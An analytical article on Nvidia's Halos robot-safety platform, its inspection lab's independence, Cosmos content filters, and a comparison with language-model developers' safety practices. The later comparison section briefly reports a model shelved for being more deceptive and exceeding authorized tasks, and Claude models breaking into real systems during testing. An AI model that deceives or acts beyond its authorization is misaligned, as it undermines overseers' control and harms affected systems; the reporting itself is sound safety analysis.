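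Suppose a forklift is backing out of the trailer at 2 meters per second when a worker enters the restricted area. The forklift brakes at 1 m/s², gently enough to keep the load in place, so it needs 2 seconds and 2 meters to stop. Let D_DS be 1.2 meters, the traditional allowance for a pressure-sensitive floor mat, and let Z be 0.2 meters to allow for errors in the measured position. It takes 0.1 seconds to send the command and start braking.

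The formula gives the distance for a hazard that stays in place. This truck is moving toward the worker, so the table also includes the distance the truck travels before it stops. The delays are calculated as if an event reaches the integrator just before it would count as stale.

| Setting | Delay before braking | S | Truck's travel | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events stale after 0.25 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 5.2 m | 2.7 m | 7.9 m |
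| Events stale after 1 second (default) | 1.1 seconds | 6.4 m | 4.2 m | 10.6 m |
| Default, with one failed delivery to the decision maker | 3.1 seconds | 9.6 m | 8.2 m | 17.8 m |

The last row includes the integrator's default two-second wait before retrying a message. The required distance in that row is longer than a standard European trailer. Each extra tenth of a second adds 36 centimeters, 16 for the worker and 20 for the truck.

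These are worst cases, and most events should arrive much faster. But the restricted area has to be large enough for the slowest response the system accepts, and a busy loading dock may not have 10 meters to spare. Nvidia recommends the shorter limit of 200 to 250 milliseconds for low latency. That saves almost 3 meters, but the software then ignores more late warnings. A company can avoid this trade-off by using faster cameras and network connections, or by limiting the truck's speed while it is muted. At 1 meter per second, the same truck would need only 6.4 meters with the default setting.

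### Does muting make safety depend on a neural network?

A laser scanner stops the truck for anything in its way. Once the scanner is muted, the worker's safety depends on a neural network recognizing people. ISO 13849 permits muting only if other means keep people safe in the meantime, and the muting function must not weaken the safety function it suspends. The network therefore has to be about as dependable as the scanner it replaces.

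If someone enters the area once in every hour of muted operation, the system would have to miss fewer than one entry in a million to stay below the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3 million recorded entries without a miss to demonstrate this. The SIL limit applies to random hardware faults, so it is only a yardstick here, but it shows how much evidence a company would need to show that a network is as reliable as engineers expect conventional safety equipment to be.

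Nvidia responds that the truck's own sensors don't work properly in a trailer, while fixed cameras can detect people whom those sensors can't. The Safety AI Monitor catches degraded images, the integrator forwards only high-confidence events, and the final decision runs on isolated hardware. The blueprint also includes documentation support for TR 5469 and the upcoming TS 22440. Nvidia concludes that the result is "more reliable safety coverage than inside-out alone can provide".

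This argument is convincing if the alternative is a truck whose sensors an operator switches off by hand, but much less so if the alternative is a slow truck with working sensors. None of the measures Nvidia lists would catch a worker the network misses in a clear image, and requiring high confidence could make such misses more common. Nvidia gives no miss rate in the launch post.

The latest release of Nvidia's blueprint can run the whole chain on simulated camera footage, in which each person's exact position is known, and score whether the warning started and ended at the right time. The tool is still a preview, and a network may detect simulated workers more easily than real ones in dirty clothes and bad light. A company could also leave some protection on during muting, such as a bumper that stops the truck on contact.

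### What TÜV Rheinland approved

TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for automated trailer loading. A safety concept describes the hazards, the safety functions and how the parts should work together. Inspecting it can reveal a missing function or an unsafe rule, but it doesn't show how often the finished system fails to detect a worker. The inspection also doesn't cover the cameras, settings and truck at a particular warehouse.

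The underlying platform has a separate status. At the June launch, Nvidia (2026) said TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor bridge for "functional safety certification readiness". TÜV Rheinland was therefore still checking whether the platform was ready for certification. It had probably completed part of this work by February, when Nvidia listed a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the platform's safety documents.

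| Item | Assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concept for trailer loading | TÜV Rheinland | Inspected |
| Thor chip and Halos Core, under the car standard ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD | Inspected |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and sensor bridge, for robots | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection for certification readiness under way in June 2026 |
| Outside-In Safety Blueprint | None named | Early access, with some features unsuitable for production |

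GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* refers to TÜV SÜD's "certification" of Halos Core, a stronger term than the "inspection" in Nvidia's own announcement. But Nvidia also described Halos Core as certified to automotive safety standards in its technical post from the same day.

In late November 2026, Nvidia still described Halos OS on its *Robotics Safety* page as a "safety-certified operating system foundation for robotics". It didn't name a certificate, version or assessor there, and it referred readers to the current certification documents for IGX Thor's configuration and scope. "Safety-certified" may refer to the automotive work or to components such as QNX, so the phrase isn't good evidence that TÜV Rheinland has certified the robot platform.

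The blueprint's software is further from approval. In the notes for version 1.3, Nvidia says some features are in alpha and companies shouldn't use them in production. Nvidia also advertises the blueprint as open source, but according to the notes for an earlier version, the published code is under Nvidia's own license, not an open-source one.

### Agility's Digit

Agility's system for detecting people around Digit, by contrast, relies on the robot's onboard sensors and will include IGX Thor and Halos Core. Agility also plans to have Nvidia's inspection lab examine Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity, but an outside body will then decide whether to certify the robot. According to 杨, Velagapudi expects humanoids to work mainly in structured warehouses for now, and to move into shops, hospitals and construction later.

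Nvidia's blueprint includes a separate preview in which fixed cameras measure the distance between Digit and a person in a synthetic warehouse scene. The robot slows down when someone is less than 2 meters away and makes an emergency stop at less than 1 meter. These distances are suitable for a demonstration but too short for many real situations. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers the last meter in 0.63 seconds, and the program that receives the commands collects them for 0.1 seconds before acting.

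The sample code in the integration guide can also send an unsafe command, because it goes through a batch of events and keeps only the command for the last one. If one worker is 0.8 meters from the robot and another is 5 meters away, the batch may contain a stop event followed by an all-clear, and the code then sends the command for normal operation. This order is likely because the integrator puts critical events first, according to Nvidia's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)*. Nvidia's complete program may handle this correctly, but a developer who copies the sample should change it to keep the most cautious command.

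A stop command is also harder to carry out for a two-legged robot. An emergency stop can cut power to an ordinary robot arm's motors while brakes hold its joints in place. A forklift that loses power rolls or brakes to a halt and stays upright. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over if it loses power mid-step.

The fall can injure the person the stop was supposed to protect. When a rigid pole 1.75 meters tall, about the height of an adult, topples over, its top hits the ground at 26 km/h. A robot with limp joints would crumple and probably land more softly. But if a robot of that height stopped 1 meter from a worker, it could still fall on them, and it might be carrying a crate.

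This is why two-legged robots need their own safety rules. ISO 25785-1, which Nvidia was contributing to in June 2026, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Such a robot has to stop moving toward the person while keeping its balance, which may take another step or two. It can then stand still under power, or crouch into a stable position and switch its motors off.

The stopping time T in the distance formula therefore has to include those steps. If the robot takes one second to stop after a delay of 0.35 seconds, a person approaching at walking speed covers 2.2 meters in the full 1.35 seconds, more than twice the preview's stopping distance.

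Digit needs working motors, sensors and software to balance, so it depends on them to reach a safe state. A self-driving car that has to steer to the roadside after a fault also depends on working systems, but it can stay upright without power. A fault in Digit's balance system could both cause a fall and prevent a safe stop. Besides detecting people reliably, the robot needs backup power and control that last until it is stable.

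## The Halos inspection lab and what its certificates mean

The Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether other companies have built Nvidia's safety hardware and software into their products correctly. Nvidia opened it in January 2025 as the DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab and later renamed it. Agility plans to have Nvidia's inspectors at the lab review its robot, Digit, before an outside body decides whether to certify the robot.

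### What the lab may inspect

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American organization that assesses inspectors and certifiers, accredited the lab on January 2, 2025. The accreditation follows ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. It confirms that the inspectors are competent, consistent, and impartial, but it doesn't evaluate any car or robot.

The original scope covered only cars. ANAB added robots, industrial machines and farm machinery in June 2025. The table summarizes the scope in ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025).

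| Field | Standards or regulations | What inspectors compare the product with |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety of cars | ISO 26262 | Nvidia's safety manuals and requirements for integrators |
| SOTIF | ISO 21448 | Nvidia's technical safety requirements for carmakers and suppliers |
| Cybersecurity of cars | ISO/SAE 21434 | Nvidia's security guidelines, manuals and sensor profiles |
| AI in safety functions | ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The standards themselves |
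| Vehicle regulations | UN Regulations 13-H, 79, 152, 155, 157 and 171 | The regulations themselves |
| Robots and industrial machines | IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 | Nvidia's application note for IGX |
| Farm machinery | ISO 25119 and ISO 18497 | Nvidia's application note for IGX |

The six UN regulations cover braking, steering, automatic emergency braking, cybersecurity, automated lane keeping and driver assistance. Carmakers need approval under such regulations to sell cars in Europe and many other markets.

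The method in every row is a review of documentation. When Nvidia opened the lab, it expected to add testing, but the June 2025 scope doesn't include any. The name "lab" is therefore slightly misleading, because so far it is a group of experts who read other companies' safety documents.

In most rows, the inspectors also use requirements that Nvidia derived from the standards. For robots, these are in a single application note on using IGX in safety-related systems. This is probably the note on the same subject that Nvidia provides only under a nondisclosure agreement. If so, a warehouse operator can't look up the requirements an inspected robot had to meet.

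The scope is also limited for humanoids. In its announcement of the extension, ANAB (2025) lists only IEC 61508 for them. The June 2025 scope doesn't include ISO 25785-1, which deals specifically with robots that have to balance.

### Who the members are

The lab had 43 member companies in June 2026. Sixteen worked on cars, 23 on robots and four on both. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a newer total. The first participants were Sony's American semiconductor business and Continental. The robotics members include Boston Dynamics, the forklift maker KION and the chipmaker Infineon. Agility and the sensor maker Ouster joined in June 2026.

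Membership in the lab doesn't mean a company has passed an inspection. NexCOBOT, a Taiwanese supplier of robot controllers, announced in June 2025 that it had joined, according to Digital Engineering 24/7 (2025). In March 2026, the security company SecEdge (2026) announced that its product was "onboarding" to the lab. Neither announcement reported the result of an inspection.

Some members are certifiers themselves. SGS, a Swiss testing company that can issue final certificates for products the lab has inspected, joined in 2025. Automotive World reports that SGS sees the collaboration as part of a plan to add at least 200 million Swiss francs in revenue from digital services by 2027. SGS now has an interest in the success of a lab whose reports it may have to question, in addition to the usual commercial interest certifiers have because their clients pay them.

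### One robot's route to a certificate

Suppose a company builds a delivery cart for hospitals on Nvidia's IGX Thor computer. A laser scanner detects people, and a safety microcontroller cuts power to the motors if the computer reports a fault.

Nvidia designed IGX Thor without knowing about this cart. ISO 26262's term for a part developed this way is "safety element out of context". The part's developer has to document any assumptions about the final product, and whoever builds the product has to show that those assumptions are true. An excellent chip doesn't make the cart safe if the cart's designers ignore them.

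The company therefore asks the lab to inspect the integration. According to Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the process starts with a meeting where the lab hands over its checklists. A series of audits follows, each ending with a written list of open points, and then the lab issues its report.

Suppose one requirement is that the motors lose power within 100 milliseconds of a fault signal. The company submits a timing analysis that allows 70 milliseconds for the microcontroller. An inspector notices that the analysis omits the power switch, which takes another 80. The total is therefore 150 milliseconds, and at 2 meters per second the cart would travel 30 centimeters before losing power instead of the permitted 20. The inspector records an open point. The company fits a switch that opens in 20 milliseconds, corrects the analysis and resubmits it.

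This work is useful, and Nvidia's engineers are probably the best at it, since they know what the chip does when it fails. But a review of documents can't show that the switch sticks when it gets hot, or that the factory is still fitting the old one. ISO/IEC 17020 does require inspectors to verify the integrity of information that others supply, but checking a timing report doesn't test the switch itself. The requirement's wording appears in BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), a draft Bahamian standard identical to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020.

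The company then takes the lab's report and certificate to an outside certifier such as UL Solutions. Nvidia says the certifier won't have to evaluate the platform from scratch, because the inspectors worked from "preassessed" parts. In June 2026, however, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and Halos OS for certification readiness, so a certifier would have to check what the earlier assessments covered.

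UL Solutions also has to examine everything specific to the cart, including whether the company identified the right hazards, whether the scanner can detect a patient who has fallen on the floor, and whether a fully loaded cart stops in time on wet linoleum. These factors have little to do with Nvidia's chip, and they are likely to determine whether the cart hurts anyone.

### What each document confirms

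| Document | Issuer | What the issuer confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation certificate | ANAB | The lab is competent and impartial | Whether any product is safe |
| Inspection report | The lab | How the product's documents compare with the requirements | Whether the real product matches its documents |
| Inspection certificate | The lab | The documents meet the requirements inspected | The rest of the cart's design and its behavior in use |
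| Final certificate | An outside certifier | The product meets a stated standard | Installation at each site, maintenance and later changes |

Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body may leave the results out of a certificate if it can also produce a report that contains them. The certificate alone may not show which requirements the inspectors checked, so a hospital considering the cart should ask for the report, which has to identify the item inspected.

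Nvidia calls products that pass inspection "Halos Certified", which blurs the distinction between inspection and certification. ANAB accredited the lab for inspection. That accreditation doesn't include ISO/IEC 17065, the separate standard for product certification. Nvidia's description of the label has since moved much closer to what the inspectors do. In March 2026, Nvidia wrote that a Halos Certified product had passed "rigorous inspections" and met "the highest standards". By July, it had changed this to "rigorous product documentation inspections" and "rigorous standards".

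Nvidia also advertises that 80 countries recognize ANAB, and refers to an international treaty on the mutual recognition of certificates. The arrangement is actually between accreditation bodies, which agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. It helps a German certifier trust that the lab's inspectors are competent, but it doesn't require regulators there to approve the cart.

### Is the lab independent?

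ANAB accredited the lab under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, which sorts inspection bodies by independence. A type A body has no part in designing, making, selling or using the items it inspects. A type B body belongs to a company that does some of these things and inspects only for that company. A type C body also belongs to such a company but may inspect for others.

ANAB lists Nvidia's lab as a "Type C (second party) body". A second party is an organization with an interest in the product, such as a buyer. Only Type A bodies may provide third-party inspections, which are what people usually mean by independent checks.

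European Accreditation's *Question 44.2 C type inspection body and organization* (2022) explains that a manufacturer may house a Type C inspection body, but the person who designs or supplies an item normally can't also inspect it. The company needs safeguards that separate the two jobs. This matters at Nvidia because, according to 杨, its engineers do preliminary checks for robot makers and help with engineering changes where necessary. An engineer who suggests a faster switch for the cart shouldn't later approve it, but a colleague may, even though Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling more computers for carts.

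A new edition of the standard, published in March 2026, merges types B and C into a single "non-A" type. Inspection bodies have three years to switch to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The lab is very unlikely to qualify as type A. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) states that a type A body can't belong to a legal entity that designs or supplies the inspected items or competing ones, and ANAB's certificate names Nvidia Corporation itself. Moving the lab into a subsidiary wouldn't be enough unless Nvidia gave up any ability to influence the results. The current certificate expires on January 2, 2027, so Nvidia has to renew it before the transition period ends.

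ANAB belongs to ANSI, the American standards organization. In Nvidia's June 2026 announcement, ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, said the accreditation confirms the program's "competence and impartiality to evaluate robotic AI systems". A type C body can be impartial, because ISO/IEC 17020 defines impartiality as the presence of objectivity, which requires that conflicts of interest either don't exist or don't affect the work. Independence concerns who owns and controls the inspector, so an inspector can be impartial without being independent, though there is still reason to prefer an independent one.

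Others have blurred this difference, though ANAB's own listing makes plain that the lab is not independent of Nvidia. In 2025, Riccardo Mariani, Nvidia's vice president of industry safety, described the lab's work as "rigorous, independent evaluation". Nvidia's *機器人技術安全*, the Chinese version of its robot safety page, says the lab reviews Halos systems "independently". ANSI's statement, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), has "Independent Assurance" in its headline, but the text applies the word to ANAB's check on the lab, which is correct because ANAB is independent of Nvidia.

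Nvidia has good reason to be strict about integration errors, because if a robot built without following the safety manual injured someone, Nvidia's reputation would also suffer. Its incentives are much worse when the mistake is in the manual itself. An inspector checking a product against Nvidia's requirements isn't looking for errors in those requirements, and an inspector who did find one would have to report it against their own employer.

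Nvidia's trailer-loading guide, for example, suggests a crash-detection setting that is much too slow to protect people. A company that used this setting would be following Nvidia's advice. The lab might object, depending on the application note, but an outside certifier should object regardless.

### Nvidia's roles in the standards committees

Nvidia also helps write the standards behind the inspections. It says it is the convenor, or leader, of the experts who draft both IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, the upcoming specification for AI in functional safety. It also leads an ad hoc group, AhG 30, in the IEC committee for industrial automation.

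A convenor can't impose a text, because an international standard such as IEC 61508 needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and engineers from competing companies help draft it. Standards bodies rely on industry experts because few other people know how these systems fail. An AI safety committee with no AI chip designers would probably produce worse rules.

Influence over a draft is harder to notice than a vote. Suppose the experts have to decide what a developer must prove before a neural network may help protect workers. They could require the developer to measure how often the network misses people, or they could accept a monitor that checks the camera images, together with a documented development process. The second option would suit Nvidia better, because its trailer-loading software already has such a monitor and the company hasn't given a miss rate for the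 software. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has pushed for wording like this. But Nvidia could lead the drafting, sell a product that meets the resulting standard and inspect its customers against it, and the people reviewing the drafts should know that.

### Gateway or shared evidence?

Some observers think Nvidia's main aim is commercial. Liang's *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (2026) takes this view in its headline. TMTPost's *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关*, a Chinese article from June 2026, calls Halos the first toll booth of the robot era and compares it with CUDA. Nvidia gave CUDA away, universities taught it, and researchers wrote so much software for it that switching to another company's chips became expensive. TMTPost argues that Halos adds a "compliance lock", since a robot maker that switched would also have to replace its safety evidence.

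Nvidia's answer is that companies shouldn't all have to repeat the same work. Suppose that assessing the computing platform takes 6 person-years and assessing the rest of a robot takes 4. If each of the lab's 23 robotics-only members did both assessments itself, the total would be 230 person-years. If they shared one platform assessment and each spent another half a person-year checking the integration, the total would be about 110. Each company would also have more time to work on its own hazards.

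The saving depends heavily on this split. If the platform takes 2 person-years and the rest takes 8, the total falls only from 230 to 198. TMTPost estimates, without explaining where the figure comes from, that the lab could cut certification from four or five years to about two. That would require the platform and other repeated work to account for more than half of the time. For a humanoid, the hardest part is probably showing that it detects people reliably and stops without falling on them, and most of that evidence has to come from the robot maker.

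If the shared platform assessment misses a design error, all 23 companies inherit it. But once one company finds the error, Nvidia can correct it for all of them.

Most of the lock-in comes from the computer rather than the lab. If the hospital-cart company switched to another chip, it could keep its hazard analysis and many of its tests. But it would have to assess the new platform, and the lab's report would no longer apply because it covers the integration of Nvidia's parts. The same happens when a company replaces any safety-certified component.

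Robot makers can also avoid the lab. IEC 61508 doesn't require Nvidia's hardware or its inspection, and a company can take a robot with a different computer straight to TÜV SÜD. Suppliers may have less choice. Nvidia calls the lab "the entry point to NVIDIA Halos" and tells sensor makers that the lab's certificate gives carmakers confidence that the sensor makers' components work safely with its platform. If carmakers on that platform began to buy only Halos Certified sensors, a lidar company would need the approval of Nvidia's inspectors to reach those customers.

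Calling the lab a "gateway" still overstates its role. The word would become more accurate if customers, insurers or certifiers started to require the lab's certificate. Nvidia could reduce that risk by publishing its requirements for robots and letting independent (type A) bodies carry out the same inspections. Partners would still benefit from shared evidence, and they could use an inspector that doesn't sell computers.

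### The missing results

Almost two years after the lab opened, there appears to be no public inspection report, no published refusal and no final certificate whose holder credits the lab. Nvidia says TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX recognize the lab as part of their certification process. It doesn't specify how much of the lab's work they accept without repeating it, so the promised savings haven't been publicly verified.

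Confidentiality explains some of this silence. Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body has to keep a client's information confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release. A company that fails an inspection has little reason to agree. So inspections may have taken place, and even led to certificates, without the public knowing.

Nvidia could publish totals without naming companies, but a pass rate would be of little use. Partners can presumably fix their open points and resubmit, so most that persist should eventually pass. It would help more to know how many serious integration errors the inspectors found, and how many more the outside certifiers later found in the same products. Many later finds would mean that the lab misses a lot, while few would be good evidence for the lab, provided the certifiers had done their own checks.

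## Comparison with functional-safety requirements and language-model developers' practice

Nvidia's inspection lab is part of a system in which a company collects evidence that it meets a standard's requirements and another party examines that evidence. The Cosmos filters are not part of such a system. They more closely resemble the safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built for the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

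| | Cosmos guardrails | Halos | Leading language-model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Offensive or abusive video, recognizable faces | Injuries caused by a car or robot | Help with weapons or hacking, harmful content, models that deceive or exceed their instructions |
| Stated target | No number | ASIL and SIL grades, and example rates such as one serious conflict per 20,000 hours | Capability thresholds, mostly in words |
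| Evidence published | The number of red-team tests, but no error rates | Certificates, methods and crash-test scores, but few failure rates | Test results for each major model, incident reports |
| Who checks it | Nvidia's red team | TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and Nvidia's own lab | The developers, with some outside testers |
| When a check finds a problem | No video | A fallback plan, braking or a stop | A refusal, a weaker model's answer or a withheld release |
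| When a check misses a problem | The user gets the video | Someone may be hit | A user gets dangerous help, or a model does damage itself |

Only Halos has numerical failure targets. The language-model developers publish more about their test results, and OpenAI has publicly held back a model because of them.

### Are the Cosmos filters safety functions?

An engineer assessing the light beams that guard a metal press needs to know which hazard they address, how often they may fail, what state they put the press in, and who has independently assessed them. The Cosmos filters differ from the light beams on these points.

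The hazard is a video that someone shouldn't see or that shows a real person in a degrading way. Nvidia describes the guardrail package as a "content safety model".

Nvidia hasn't stated a required failure rate, although it could set one and afford the testing. To support a promise of at most one harmful video per 100,000 harmless prompts, it would need about 300,000 clips without a failure, by the rule of three. Nvidia estimates that generating a clip takes three minutes on two processors, so 100 pairs of processors could generate them all in about six days. One person could watch them in roughly 660 hours. Nvidia would first have to define "harmful" more precisely.

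The safe state of the Cosmos guardrails is to output no video. When the prompt filter blocks a request, Nvidia displays an error message. This is safe on a web page, but if a developer has connected Cosmos 3 to a robot arm, blocking a prompt only stops new movements from being sent to it. The robot's controller determines whether the arm then holds its load, drops it or completes its last swing. Developers can also turn the filters off in the settings, whereas a press would fail its safety assessment if its operator could turn off the light beams that way.

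No outside body has published an assessment of the filters against a standard. Nvidia's red team tested them, and they let dangerous robot tasks through in the one brief outside test.

The filters therefore screen content but don't serve as safety functions. Nvidia doesn't claim that they prevent injuries, so this is a problem only if a robot maker assumes from the word "guardrail" that they do.

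### How a filter's error can reach a machine

A content filter can still affect physical safety indirectly, because developers train machines on the videos that pass it. If the filter misses a clip of a robot doing something dangerous, a robot trained on that clip may copy the behavior. Blocking too much can also cause harm, and a developer is less likely to notice it.

Suppose a developer requests 100,000 driving clips, of which 1,000 show an injured person on the road. The filter rejects 60% of those because of the blood, and 1% of the others. That leaves 400 clips of injured people among about 98,400, so their share falls from 1% to 0.4%. Each rejection is defensible as a content decision, but together they make a car trained on this footage worse at recognizing someone lying on the road, because it has less than half the intended training examples.

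Used this way, the filter is a tool that shapes the training data, so Topan and colleagues' rule for errors in automatic labels should apply to it too. A developer can start by logging every rejected request and comparing the mix of scenes before and after filtering.

### What language-model developers do

Twelve AI companies have published policies on catastrophic risks. These policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, typically pair a dangerous capability with a required response. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must not release it without filters that reliably block requests for that help.

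*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these policies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, not how safe the models are, and predate the policies and tests of 2026.

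Language-model developers now do several things that have no counterpart in Cosmos. Both Cosmos and the chatbots have classifiers that check inputs and outputs, but a chatbot can respond more flexibly to a doubtful request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, much as a car might slow down after a fault instead of stopping in its lane.

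Outside testers also examine the models' most dangerous abilities. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability.

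Alignment tests measure whether a model does what its developer intends, including when it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in these tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

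Language-model developers have also reported failures. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the tests during cybersecurity testing. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of a failure in a car or robot that runs its software.

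OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, which is the kind of decision functional safety exists to produce. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. If the model had passed, no outside certifier could have withheld approval. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies reserve this kind of discretion in writing, using phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

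California's law may even encourage vagueness, because a company that has promised a specific failure rate is easier to fine than one that has promised to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues write that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### Nvidia's frontier-risk document

Nvidia has a policy of this kind too. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which took effect in August 2025, describes how the company rates its models. At that time, Nvidia was not developing any frontier models, which the document defines as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Nvidia now calls its largest Cosmos 3 model "frontier-scale", a looser term that doesn't show whether the model meets that definition.

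Each product gets a rating from 1 to 5 for its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings sets its level. Robotics and transportation products start at level 3. Agents that act without a user's approval are at level 5, which presumably includes driverless-car software. Level 5 requires approval from "an independent committee", with Nvidia's own AI ethics committee given as the example.

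Engineers then score each hazard with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the result lies between 1 and 64. The middle bracket stands for severity. A robot that cuts off someone's fingertip and a robotaxi that kills a family of five both score the maximum of 4, because the harm is permanent and instantaneous in each case. The ASIL method separates light injuries from deadly ones, so Nvidia's car engineers already have a better measure of severity.

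In the document's worked example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a risk of 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding an invisible watermark reduce it to 5. The formula can't produce 49; the nearest possible score is 48. A drop from 48 to 5 might require prompt blocking to lower the frequency from "high" to "very low", but the document gives no probabilities for these labels. An engineer could therefore record a large reduction in risk without knowing how many prompts the filter misses.

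Simkin and colleagues list the Cosmos filters, pre-Guard for input and post-Guard for output, among the measures that make a hazard less frequent. But the hazards they identify for frontier models are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. A filter for nudity and gore does little against most of these, though it might stop some propaganda videos, and blurring faces makes a convincing deepfake harder to produce. The list doesn't include injury by a machine. The filters are reasonable mitigations for offensive video, but their inclusion in the document doesn't make them more widely important.

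Simkin and colleagues also suggest confidence levels for test results. A rough assessment with 50% confidence is enough during development, they suggest, while figures for a model's public page could have 95% to 99%. The Cosmos guardrail's page contains no such figures.

### ASIMOV and physical common sense

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark for robot models is the closest comparison with Nvidia's work, because it applies a language-model developer's methods to physical harm. It is named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented laws for robots.

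*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced a test of how often a model's judgment of what is safe matches that of human raters. A constitution here is a set of safety rules in ordinary language that a developer places at the start of a model's prompt. Automatically revising one generated constitution raised the match rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind also trained a robot model on questions of this kind, so a good score may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

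*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version with three parts, two of them based on reports from American emergency rooms. In one case, a three-year-old had a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would reduce the danger.

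The third part tests whether a model stays within the limits of a particular robot. The instructions might limit each arm to 10 kilograms, require both arms for heavier objects and forbid lifting anything over 20 kilograms. The model is given a picture and has to point to the objects it may lift. Pointing to a forbidden object counts as a violation.

| Part | Material | Items | Result in September 2025 |
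|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Written scenes | 319 | The three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury, but the best score on an action's effect was 74% |
| Video | Generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment for stepping in within 0.75 seconds on average |
| Constraints | Generated pictures | 164 | Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

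The models were much better at identifying danger in text than at applying that information to a picture or an action. GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower when it recognized risks from video instead of written descriptions. An average timing error of 0.75 seconds is also large for a robot, because a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.2 meters in that time.

Five people labeled each written scene and each video, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the labels more reliable but may also remove the situations that are hardest to judge. The researchers also removed generated videos that broke the laws of physics. The Cosmos filters don't check for this, though a robot maker would benefit from such a check.

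ASIMOV is much too small to demonstrate a low failure rate. A model that answered all 319 written questions correctly could still be wrong about 1% of the time (again by the rule of three). The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but not for deriving a SIL.

### The 2026 robot models

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. One of its models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and passes the movements to a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and instructions into motor commands. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for the software company eesel AI, gives the figures from Google DeepMind's safety chart:

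| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 meter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The progress since ER 1.6, which was only a few months old, is striking. Two general-purpose models had outperformed ER 1.6, even though it was specialized. Google DeepMind designed the test and built the winning model, but it also published its earlier product's poor score and compared itself with competitors. Nvidia has done neither for the Cosmos filters.

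A score of 93% is still far below what a safety function needs. If every error were a missed person and people came within a meter of the robot 100 times a day, the robot would miss someone about seven times a day. Some of the errors may be false alarms, so the number of misses could be lower.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind doesn't present this ability as certified protection. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) forbids use in healthcare, transportation and other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Nvidia has a similar disclaimer for Cosmos 3, so both companies leave certified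 protection to whoever builds the robot.

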